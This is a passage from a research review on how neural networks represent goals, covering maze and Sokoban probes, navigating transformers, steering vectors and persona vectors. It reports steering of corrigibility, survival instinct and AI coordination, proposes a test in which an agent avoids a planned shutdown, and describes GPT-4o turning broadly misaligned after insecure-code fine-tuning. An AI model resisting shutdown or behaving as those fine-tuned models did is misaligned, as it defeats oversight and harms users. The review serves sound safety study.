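The difference in tasks seems more important. In a maze without loops, a wrong turn only adds the steps needed to walk back, and the maze network's training barely discounted later reward. In Sokoban, a wrong push can forfeit the whole reward for the level. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on a small version of Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the agent. They found little sign of a map covering the rest of the episode, but their probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. These results are preliminary too,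 but they suggest that how far ahead an agent plans depends on what its task rewards. The maze network's reflex-like choices may therefore be due more to the maze task and the network's lack of memory than to its small size, as the commenter who blamed the simple task suspected.

The Sokoban studies don't test the prediction that stronger agents will have a single goal. In every training level, the reward came from getting boxes onto targets, and nothing like the training corner competed with this. A suitable experiment would keep the targets in one region during training and then move them. An agent that plans well might push the boxes to the new targets, or it might plan a route to the region where the targets used to be. An agent can plan and still have several goals. Turner made a related point in the 2023 thread when he said that an agent made of shards could still choose actions by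 their modelled consequences.

### Plans on a grid

The Sokoban plans were easy to find for much the same reason as the cheese. Every position in a DRC channel corresponds to a square on the board, so Bush and colleagues knew where to look for information about each square before they trained a probe. Many of the channels Taufeeque and colleagues later examined are shifted by a square or two, but the shift is constant within each channel and can be corrected. The Pac-Man agent and the networks without memory have the same correspondence between activations and squares.

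Bush and colleagues chose to look for information about single squares because both the game and the network are laid out as grids. They warn that the assumption that plans are represented square by square is unlikely to hold for all agents, and give the example of fully connected networks that control simulated bodies. Researchers studying such a network would have to probe all the activations in a layer at once. They would also need a good guess about the form its plans take, which Bush and colleagues could base on the Sokoban board.

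## Transformers and language models on grid navigation tasks

When a transformer is given a maze as text, its activations are not laid out like the maze, so researchers looking for where it represents the goal's location don't know in advance which activations to examine. In small transformers trained only on navigation, researchers have still found internal maps of the maze and edited them. The activations of general-purpose language models given a maze in the prompt have been harder to read and much harder to edit.

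### Maps in small maze-solving transformers

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each text lists the pairs of connected squares in random order, names the starting square and the target, and ends with the shortest path between them. Every square has its own token. The models learned by predicting the next token. In tests, they received the text up to the marker that opens the path and generated the rest.

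One model, called jirpy, has 9.6 million parameters and was trained on mazes with forks. In new 6×6 mazes, it wrote exactly the right path 82.4 per cent of the time and reached the target 99.2 per cent of the time. Only 84 per cent of its paths stayed within the walls, so in at least 15 per cent of mazes it reached the target by going through a wall. It could do this because it only writes a list of squares, and no environment blocks illegal steps.

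The researchers looked for information about the walls in the activations at the marker, where the model has read the whole maze but has not yet written a step. For every square and each of the four directions, they trained a linear probe *p* on the activations *g* and predicted a wall if *g* · *p* > 0.5. At the second layer, these probes reconstructed the maze with average accuracy above 90 per cent. This average slightly overstates how much the activations reveal about the maze, since the outer walls are always present and a probe can learn to predict them without any information about the particular maze.

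A second model, hallway, formed no clear linear map. It has 1.2 million parameters and trained only on mazes without forks, where it had to choose a direction on the first step and could then follow the corridor by finding the next connected square. One of its attention heads drew almost entirely on squares one step away from the current one. In their poster for *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues attribute the missing map to the easier task. This is plausible, but hallway is also much smaller than jirpy. The task isn't the whole explanation, because some of the other models they trained solved mazes well without a map that linear probes could read.

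These results are correlational. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use such maps. They studied two transformers of about 19 million parameters, Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes respectively. The mazes are written as text, with a semicolon after each pair of connected squares. Some attention heads in Stan's first layer, and all four in Terry's, copy information about the two squares to that semicolon, so the activations there represent the connection.

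The researchers isolated this information with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, without anyone specifying what the features should mean. Terry has one feature for each connection, while Stan has two, one specific to the connection and one common to all semicolons. The researchers think this is why earlier attempts to edit such models with a single probe direction failed.

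When the researchers switched on the feature for a connection that wasn't in the maze, the model often planned a path that used it. This worked in 35 per cent of cases for Stan. Switching features off generally worked less well. It never worked for Stan, because the test needed mazes with one more connection than Stan had trained on, and Stan could not handle the longer text.

These edits changed what the models represented about the walls. The researchers did not try to change the target, which remained a square named in the text. The 2023 poster lists retargeting as a question for future work.

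### A compass in a taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas studied a much larger transformer that was also trained on a single task. Keyon Vafa and colleagues had trained it in 2024 on random walks through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. They concluded that the model was far from having learned the street map, because its routes implied streets that don't exist.

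Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the model. From the activations at one layer, they could identify the taxi's current intersection at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections. The model's illegal turns came mostly from errors in tracking the taxi's location. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and on unusual rides the pattern for a wrong intersection can become the strongest.

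The finding most relevant to goals is that researchers can edit parts of this model's navigation separately. One part represents the taxi's position and makes legal turns there more likely. When the researchers replaced the pattern for one intersection with that for another, the model chose the right turn for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 scenes, compared with 8 per cent for random intersections. Another part, which they call a goal compass, represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. Setting it to a chosen direction made the taxi go that way for 12 moves, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, the turns stayed legal but the taxi had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

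A false compass reading resembles a false value in one of the cheese-tracking channels, since both change where the destination seems to be. Beckmann and colleagues also found a single direction in the activations that controls how directly the taxi heads for its destination, from extreme wandering to nearly the shortest path. This direction is closer to a motive, because it changes how strongly the model pursues the destination without changing the destination itself. But it may just represent an estimate of how much the current ride is wandering, which helps predict the next turn because the training rides wandered.

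The training data strongly affected which of these parts the model had. A model of the same size trained on slightly noisy shortest paths had a compass nearly as good, with an error of 23 degrees, but only 17.1 per cent of intersections were readable at the same standard. A model can therefore head for its destination without an accurate map of the area in between. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* describes a similar contrast in GPT-2 models trained on grids. Models trained on random walks developed a map-like representation, while those trained on shortest paths learned a different algorithm.

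### A language model in a text grid

All of these models were trained to navigate. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead prompted an existing language model to do the task. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters and published weights. The prompt shows a grid of symbols, with one token per square, and asks the model to move from A to G in as few steps as possible. The model reasons in writing and then gives one move.

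The grids had 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side and six wall densities, from 0 (open) to 1 (a maze without loops). With ten grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid, this makes 3,000 runs. A run could last at most 1.5 times the length of the shortest path. The researchers scored a run of *T* moves by the share of moves *a*ₜ that were among the best moves π\*(*s*ₜ) from the current square:

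Acc = (1/*T*) Σₜ 1[*a*ₜ ∈ π\*(*s*ₜ)]

Accuracy fell from 97.3 per cent in the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent in the largest, and from 100 per cent in open grids to 66.6 per cent in mazes without loops. Part of the second decline comes from the measure, because two of the four moves are usually optimal in an open grid but only one is in a maze without loops. The figures don't show the best the model could do, because the researchers set its reasoning effort to low. At higher settings, it failed to finish reasoning within 10,000 tokens on large, dense grids.

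The format of the maze probably affects how well a model solves it too. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave several language models mazes either as lists of connected squares or as grids of symbols. When told to reason step by step, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 86 per cent of 5×5 mazes written as lists but only 34 per cent of those drawn as grids. Arghal and colleagues used only a grid, so their model may have made some of its errors because it misread the grid.

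An agent can also fail because it doesn't fully use its abilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the willingness to use one's capabilities towards a given goal, and found that most models are not fully goal-directed. A fall in accuracy on harder grids therefore doesn't show whether a model lacks the ability to solve them or isn't fully using it.

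### Rotated grids

The maze network tended to go to the top right wherever the cheese was. Arghal and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20B had a similar preference by reflecting, rotating and transposing their grids. In a fourth test, they swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes alters the length of the shortest path. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no significant difference in success or accuracy, with *p*-values from 0.18 to 0.95. They concluded that the model's behaviour depends on the task and not on incidental features of the grid.

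The test can miss a directional bias because it compares average accuracy. Suppose a model strongly prefers to move up. A reflection that swaps up and down will raise its accuracy if the goal was below it and lower its accuracy if the goal was above. If the original goals lay in all directions, these changes cancel, so even an agent whose preference for the top right is as strong as the maze network's could pass. A better test would check whether accuracy differs more between a grid and its reflection than between repeated runs on the same grid. Comparing accuracy for goals in different directions would be even simpler.

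### The useless key

The researchers then added a locked door and a key to the grids. In the first set, the agent had to fetch the key to get past the door, and it succeeded every time. In the second set, they removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The agent reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of these runs but picked up the key in 17 per cent. Seventy-five per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The third set had two equally short paths to the goal, with the key on one of them. The agent picked it up in 67.3 per cent of runs.

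These numbers suggest that the key attracts the agent, but each lacks a comparison. Accuracy in the second set was 97.2 per cent, so only about 2 per cent of all moves were both wrong and towards the key. Some wrong moves would lead towards the key by chance. If the key lies off the best route, well over half of wrong moves could do so, because a wrong move usually leaves that route.

The researchers also ran matched versions of the two-path grids without a key, but they don't report how often the agent took the same path there. If it chose each path half the time without a key, a rate of 67.3 per cent over about 100 runs would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Runs with and without the key shared on average only 65.6 per cent of the squares visited by either, but two runs without a key would also differ, because the model samples its moves. The agent succeeded in 71.4 per cent of runs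 with the key and 75.5 per cent without it, a difference of about four runs.

If the attraction to the key is real, it could be a second goal, like the maze network's pull towards the corner. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that it is a habit from training text, where keys are often associated with progress in games. The model could also be responding to the prompt. Even when there is no door, the prompt describes at length how keys and doors work, says the model must pick up the key before it can open a door, and states at every step whether the agent is carrying a key. A person who read these instructions might also pick up the key in case it was needed.

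Small changes to the prompt could help to separate these explanations:

- If the instructions cause the attraction, it should disappear when researchers leave them out and merely label the object a key.
- If it comes from an association with the word, it should survive that change but disappear when the same object is called a pebble.
- If the model has something more like a goal of its own, it should accept longer detours to get the key, even after the prompt has said that the key is worthless.

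These results fit the third possibility least well, because the agent nearly always reached the goal and usually left the key alone when it was off its path. Reading the model's written reasoning would also help, though a bias can affect a choice without appearing in that reasoning.

In an earlier experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that became attracted to keys. They rewarded it for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the difficult part. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected as many keys as it could and only sometimes visited chests. The agent was never rewarded for collecting keys, but it had needed a key for every reward it received. Nobody has a comparable record of what keys led to in GPT-OSS-20B's training.

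### Decoding the model's map

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to read the grid from the model's activations at the last three tokens before it begins to reason and the corresponding three after it finishes. These tokens are formatting markers and don't correspond to squares. A probe received the activations *g* from one token and the coordinates (*x*, *y*) of a square, and had to classify the square as agent, goal, wall, open or padding (outside a smaller grid).

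On 11×11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1 per cent of the time and a non-linear one 75.7 per cent. The researchers infer that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, but the design of the probe offers another explanation. A linear probe gives class *k* the score

*w*ₖ · *g* + *a*ₖ*x* + *b*ₖ*y* + *c*ₖ

and picks the class with the highest score. Two classes then tie along a straight line across the grid. Different activations can move this line but cannot turn it. Each class can therefore occupy only one straight-edged block of the map, whereas real walls are scattered. The probe would fail even if the model stored every square in a perfectly linear form. Ivanitskiy and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate linear probe for each wall. So a non-linear probe was necessary here to combine activations with coordinates, and whether the model's own code is non-linear remains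 open.

The non-linear probe could usually locate the goal and the agent, but only approximately. Across grid sizes, it labelled the true goal square correctly 83 to 99 per cent of the time and the agent's square 72 to 100 per cent, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. The most probable square was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in 15×15 grids, where two random squares inside the outer wall are on average more than eight steps apart. The probe identified walls much less clearly.

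Reading this map required a far more complex method than reading the earlier networks did. Peli Grietzer noticed a cheese-tracking channel by looking at pictures, and a probe for the Sokoban plans needed 160 parameters. The probe for GPT-OSS-20B has about three million, nearly as many as the whole maze network. A probe that large makes it harder to distinguish what the model represents from what the probe itself computes from scattered clues.

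### Whether the moves fit the map

A wrong move can be sensible for an agent that is mistaken about where things are. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the agent's actual moves.

| Grid size | Moves optimal in the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
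| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 82.5 per cent of moves fit the decoded map, and so did 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the true grid. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

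This is a reasonable explanation for some of the errors, but the true grid predicts the agent's moves at least as well as the decoded map at every size. Of the moves that didn't fit the decoded map, 86.6 per cent at size 7 and 61.1 per cent at size 15 were correct in the true grid. In those cases the model evidently had better information than the probe recovered. The decoded map is therefore an imperfect picture of what the model represents, and some of the mistakes it seems to explain may fit it by chance.

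Arghal and colleagues attribute the poorer fit to choosing a single square each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares for each, the maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as optimal, so the improvement is hard to interpret without a comparison using random nearby squares.

### Before and after reasoning

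After the model reasoned, the map was harder to decode from its activations, with accuracy falling from 75 to 60 per cent, but its next move was easier to decode. The researchers trained decoders to predict up to ten moves at once, so that no decoder could base later predictions on its earlier ones. The best decoder identified the next move 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent after. For sequences of five or more moves, activations from before reasoning gave better predictions, though the decoder got all of the first five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would do this about once in a thousand tries, but a decoder that had only learned that agents often keep going straight would also beat random guessing.

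The researchers interpret the change as a shift from the general layout towards the immediate choice. The written reasoning may explain part of this shift, because it usually settles the move before the model answers, and the model can then retrieve the move from its own text. It has little need to keep a map, or even the move, at the formatting markers where the probes were applied. This would also explain why the probes still missed the next move a third of the time.

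### Readable but hard to edit

To test whether the model uses these activations, the researchers replaced some of them with activations from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This is the same kind of test as resampling in the maze network. They tried it in 7×7 grids at three layers, one at a time, and the model's move did not change in any of 456 attempts. Replacing the activations at all layers at once did change the move, but only when they were replaced at the grid's tokens or just before the answer.

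Success when replacing activations at all layers is only weak evidence about where the goal is represented. Replacing everything the network computes at the grid tokens is almost the same as giving it the other grid, and replacing everything it computes just before the answer includes the last layer's activations, which directly determine the output.

The failures of edits at single layers are more informative. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) discusses a similar case in a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Successive layers both build the representation of the board and use it, so researchers may be able to read it at one layer but need to edit several to control it. Yet single-layer edits worked in the taxi model, a transformer with 48 layers, so neither depth nor the transformer design makes such edits impossible.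 One difference is that the taxi model has to keep track of the taxi's current position, which is not written in its input. In the text grids, A and G remain in the prompt, so later layers can look them up again after an edit.

### Assigned goals and trained-in goals

The maze network learned to pursue cheese in training, whereas GPT-OSS-20B was told to reach G in its prompt. A probe that finds G therefore finds the target of the current task. It doesn't even establish that the model represents G *as* a target, because a model asked to describe the grid would also need to represent G's location. Arghal and colleagues could test this by keeping the grids the same and asking the model to avoid G, much as the coloured borders would test it in the maze. Activations that differed between the two prompts regardless of G's location would be better candidates for a representation of the assigned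 goal.

Even then, researchers would have found how the model represents an instruction, not a lasting tendency such as whether it follows instructions at all or what it does when they leave a choice open. Only the useless key test in this study bears on such a tendency, and it is also the test where the prompt's wording is hardest to rule out as an explanation for the result.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) uses navigation to study what language models do when nobody assigns them a destination. The models move through virtual rooms and can read the letters they find there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often stopped in a room or hallway to write diary entries instead of going on to new letters. But when the researchers attached rewards to some choices, the model's behaviour often departed from the preferences it had stated. A reward announced in the text works much like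 an assigned goal, so even with this design it is hard to separate what the model was inclined to do from what it took the task to be.

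## Steering vectors carried over to language models

Replacing activations at a single layer never changed GPT-OSS-20B's move in a text grid. Adding one fixed vector to a language model's activations is a cruder edit, but it often changes what the model writes. Turner predicted this in 2023 after a similar edit worked in the maze network. He also recorded how likely he thought it was, so this is the one inference from the maze to language models that later experiments can check.

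### The forecast

The cheese vector led Mini and colleagues to predict that such simple arithmetic can "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties", which they named the algebraic value-editing conjecture. They hoped that a similarly simple approach might even remove deception from sophisticated models. But they acknowledged that the method might be a neat trick that works only where one obvious feature, such as the presence of cheese, affects decisions.

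Turner's credence that the technique could quickly remove or modify a language model's values fell from 60 per cent to 35 and then, within five days, rose to 65. He treated the maze as evidence about language models, but the last revision also drew on related work. He cautioned that the technique "working well or deeply or reliably is another question entirely".

In 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had edited its activations. Turner then claimed credit for recognizing early, and on very little evidence, that such edits mattered. He recalled his 60 per cent forecast as the chance that the technique would be a big deal for language models. The forecast he had written down was narrower. It was about values, whereas Golden Gate Claude was steered toward a topic. He also said he had made the forecast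 well before anyone ran steering vectors in language models. But his own paper on the method cites researchers who did so in 2022, though they had to run an optimization to find each vector.

### Building the vector in a transformer

Researchers call the lists of numbers that a transformer's layers update, one for each token, the residual stream. In Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, the recipe starts from two short texts, *p*₊ and *p*₋, that differ in the property of interest. The researchers run the model on both, record the residual stream just before layer *l*, and subtract:

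*v* = *h*₊ − *h*₋

Then they run the model on a new prompt, whose activations before layer *l* are *h*, and replace these with

*h*′ = *h* + *c* · *v*

where *c* sets the strength. They pad the shorter text with spaces so that the tokens line up, and they add the vector from the first token of the prompt onwards. A vector made from one-word texts therefore changes the activations of only the first few tokens, and attention carries the effect to the rest.

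One of the prompt pairs is "Love" and "Hate". GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, normally continues "I hate you because" with an insult. With the vector from this pair added, it continued with a declaration of love.

"Love" and "Hate" differ in more than affection, but subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" is still important because it removes what the two words have in common. When the researchers subtracted the activations for a blank text instead, the model kept insulting the reader.

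### GPT-2-XL and Llama 2

The fullest test on GPT-2-XL used a vector for weddings. At the best layer, more than 90 per cent of the steered model's continuations contained words related to weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without the vector. Turner and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The vector lowered perplexity by 12.5 per cent on sentences from documents about weddings and left it almost unchanged on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence gave a similar improvement on the wedding sentences but raised perplexity by 13 per cent on the others. This is good evidence that the vector does something more specific than inserting a word into the prompt.

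The most striking examples are less representative because the researchers tried pairs until they found ones that worked, then printed the best of three continuations for each. They also published some failures. The wedding vector produced gibberish at a strength of 100, and a vector meant to make the model output a special phrase after the word "goose" made its output incoherent.

Later in 2023, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied the idea to a chat model and to traits that matter for safety. They replaced the single pair with hundreds. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question *p* followed by the letter of one answer or the other, where *c*₊ shows the trait and *c*₋ shows its opposite. The vector is the average difference in activations at the answer letter:

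*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*a*(*p*, *c*₊) − *a*(*p*, *c*₋)]

One question about corrigibility, the willingness to accept changes, is whether the model consents to being changed to use more slang. Averaging over many questions should cancel effects specific to slang or to the answer letters A and B. The researchers then add the averaged vector at every token after the user's prompt.

The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat assigned to the answer showing the trait, over 50 new questions per trait. In the last two columns, the model also had written instructions to show the trait.

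| Trait | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added | Instructions only | Instructions and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
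| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

For four of the seven traits, the vector alone had more effect than the instructions alone, and for five, adding the vector to the instructions increased their effect. Adding the vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, slightly lowered the score in this test. The test questions had the same format as those used to build the vectors, which probably helped, but the vectors also worked on open questions. When GPT-4 rated free-form answers, adding a vector increased the trait and subtracting it reduced the trait in all seven cases. Larger multipliers made the text worse, so the researchers limited the vectors' strength.

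These results support a modest version of the forecast. Averages over 50 questions don't show, however, whether a vector works on each question.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual questions. They built vectors by the same method for 40 datasets and tested them on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Their measure starts from logits, the scores that a model computes for each possible next token before turning them into probabilities:

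*m* = logit(*y*₊) − logit(*y*₋)

Here *y*₊ is the answer that shows the trait. Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to measurements of *m* at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A negative slope means the vector moves the model away from the trait it was meant to produce.

For many datasets with low typical steerability, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning that increasing the vector's strength moved the model away from the trait. An average can hide this. A vector with a slope of 2 on 60 per cent of questions and −1 on the other 40 per cent still has an average slope of 0.8. A negative slope doesn't always change the model's answer, because the logits can shift without changing the order of the two answers.

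Much of this variation seems to come from how the answers were labelled or worded. In several datasets, steerability depended heavily on whether the trait's answer was labelled A or B, or whether it was "Yes" or "No". The researchers had balanced the labels when they built the vectors, so this wasn't a simple flaw in the data. The model was easier to steer on corrigibility when the corrigible answer was B, while on a self-awareness dataset it was easier to steer when the trait's answer was A. No plausible goal depends on the letter in front of an answer, so these differences aren't good evidence that the model has context-dependent goals. In other datasets most of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it could still reflect something more meaningful, such as traits that are active only in some situations.

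Largely the same datasets were easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Vectors usually kept working when the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. The vectors tended to transfer less well when the new instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour a lot. Tan and colleagues point out that this is inconvenient, because people most want to use steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

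In a master's thesis from the University of Tübingen, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) investigated why some traits are harder to steer, using 36 of these datasets and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Each vector was an average of differences, and it was more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions. For example, if two pairs have differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), their average is (1, 0), which is 63 degrees away from each difference and represents neither pair well. A trait that takes different forms in different questions could easily produce such an average.

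Braun also built vectors for the same trait from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A vector that changes corrigible answers is therefore not necessarily where the model represents corrigibility, since a quite different vector may have the same effect. In the maze, the researchers could at least check that a channel's high values followed the cheese.

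### Steering against asking

Even a reliable vector would have limited use if written instructions worked better. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the methods on 500 concepts in two instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2, Google models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The aim was to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it contained the concept (*C*), whether it dealt with the request (*I*) and whether it was fluent (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

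*O* = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

The score is zero if any of its three parts is zero, so a model that only goes on about the concept scores zero. The benchmark also tested detection, meaning how well a method tells texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. A detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
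| Instructions in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (a light form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference between averages, the closest of these methods to the vectors used in Llama 2, was among the best at detecting a concept but far behind instructions at steering. The gap between detection and steering was even larger for the linear probe. Detecting a concept in a model's activations evidently doesn't provide a good way to control it, as Arghal and colleagues also found with the goal square in a text grid. ReFT-r1, a more elaborate method that learns detection and steering together, scored 0.543 on steering.

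Most of these concepts are not values. Wu and colleagues took them from automatically generated labels, which they describe as favouring particular words over abstractions. The benchmark therefore shows that simple vectors are poor at inserting concepts into text without spoiling it, but it provides less evidence about honesty or corrigibility. The scores for sparse autoencoders may also be too low. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that such features come close to LoRA, another light form of fine-tuning, when researchers use labelled examples to choose them. But LoRA scored only 0.615 in the original comparison, so instructions would still score higher.

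The most thorough recent comparison is *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. It also measured side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Most methods have an adjustable strength, so the researchers traced how side effects grow with the intended effect. No method that edits activations had a stronger intended effect than the better of the two prompting methods without larger side effects. One of the strongest editing methods raised the concept score in the larger model by 1.30 points on the 0-to-2 scale, but the other measures generally declined. When requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the vectors often still worked, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

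Editing does have the advantage that a user can increase its strength beyond what instructions achieve, which is why Yang and colleagues consider it useful. But both models are small and date from 2024, so the exact trade-off could well be different in a frontier model.

Steering vectors may damage reasoning more than early tests indicated. In 2023, both research teams found little damage to general knowledge, but they tested it with questions that need only a short answer. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports results for multi-step school mathematics problems. The best of its three models solved 97 per cent of these normally, 93.4 per cent when instructions told it to include a concept, and 6.6 per cent with a baseline type of steering vector. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the corresponding figures were 74, 63.8 and 41.1 per cent. The paper proposes a better way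 to train vectors, and a weak baseline makes that method look stronger, but accuracy in mathematics collapsed in all three models. This matters for language-model agents because they work through long chains of steps, and an edit that slightly disturbs every token could derail them at any step.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) is closer in subject to the original forecast because its datasets include corrigibility, survival instinct and coordination with other AIs. It requires a method to change the trait, preserve the model's abilities and keep working when the input changes, all at one fixed strength. Someone deploying a steered model would face these conditions, because nobody can retune the strength for every question. The paper concludes that tests on clean inputs often hide failures.

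### Persona vectors

Turner and colleagues found most of their pairs by hand. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors and automated the search. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, explains that the procedure needs only a plain-language description of a trait. The procedure uses this description to obtain two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without. The persona vector *v* is the difference between their averages.

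A developer can suppress the trait by subtracting the vector while the model is running. The textbook suggests this as a possible remedy when fine-tuning has unintentionally changed a model's character. The remedy is incomplete because the change remains in the weights, so the trait returns when the subtraction stops.

The same vector can be used for monitoring. The simplest score for how strongly a trait is present in activations *h* is the product *v* · *h*, which *AxBench* used to detect concepts, with differences between averages as the vectors. If the average score for flattery rises during fine-tuning, a developer could pause training and look at the data before the change goes further. Monitoring may be a better use of the vectors than steering, because the simple methods in *AxBench* were much better at detecting concepts than at steering with them. But a higher score doesn't prove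 that the model flatters users more, so the developer would still have to check its behaviour.

The textbook describes later work in which researchers built ten vectors from the Big Five personality model, two for each dimension, and found that they can be combined by addition. In the maze, the cheese vector and the top-right vector also each kept its effect when the team used both.

### How the forecast did

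Turner was right that the technique would work in language models at all, which wasn't obvious at the time from results in a small convolutional network. Adding simple differences between activations changes how often chat models give corrigible or self-preserving answers, without retraining.

Whether this counts as modifying a model's values depends on what "values" means. If the word includes any lasting tendency to answer in a certain way, the forecast came true within a year. If it means what a capable model pursues over a long task, none of these experiments tested the forecast. The conjecture's stronger claim, that the change would be deep, has little support so far. Stronger edits damage other abilities, and the effects vary from question to question, which is consistent with Turner's caveat about reliability.

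A single forecast also gives little evidence about the method behind it. Someone who gives a claim a 65 per cent chance expects such claims to fail about a third of the time, so even a clear success would be only slight evidence that Turner's judgement was better than that of someone who had said 50 per cent.

### What a working vector shows about goals

Turner and colleagues speculated that adding a vector "changes the model's currently active mixture of goals and priorities". If so, the language-model results would extend the maze results, with vectors strengthening one context-dependent goal at the expense of another. But vectors also work on things that aren't goals, which is a problem for this interpretation.

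One steering vector for GPT-2-XL came from the sentences "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France". With it, the model continued a sentence about people who want to see the tower by sending them to the Vatican. This vector changed at most something like a belief, the "Anger" and "Calm" pair changed the tone, and the wedding vector changed the topic. Steering works in all these cases, and it requires only that a property of text correspond approximately to a direction in the activations. Its success with survival instinct is therefore roughly what we should expect whether or not the model has a goal of surviving.

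GPT-2-XL is also an awkward case for shard theory, which holds that goals form through reinforcement. It had been trained only to predict text and had never received a reward. If a model trained without rewards is this easy to steer, then steering a model trained with them can't show that the rewards produced the parts being steered.

The Llama 2 vectors do not behave much like the cheese vector, since they are not tied to a position in a scene and usually work whether added or subtracted. Turner applied the method from the maze network to Llama 2, and it worked there too, but apparently for different reasons.

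To test whether a vector changes a model's goals, researchers would have to look at what the steered model does as well as which answer it picks. For example, they could give a language-model agent a long task and let it discover in a file that someone plans to shut it down before it finishes. They could then run it with the survival-instinct vector added and with it subtracted. If the vector changes a goal, the agent should take more or fewer steps to avoid the shutdown, including steps not mentioned in the questions used to build the vector. Its answers to factual questions about when the shutdown will happen should stay the same. If those answers change, the vector may have hidden the shutdown from the agent, much as the cheese vector hid the cheese.

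## How training shapes motives in language-model agents

Training changes a model's weights, so its effects last, unlike those of a steering vector. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then tested what else the models did. The design resembles that of Langosco and colleagues, who trained agents with the cheese in one region of the maze and then tested them with it elsewhere.

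### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 requests for Python code. The answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

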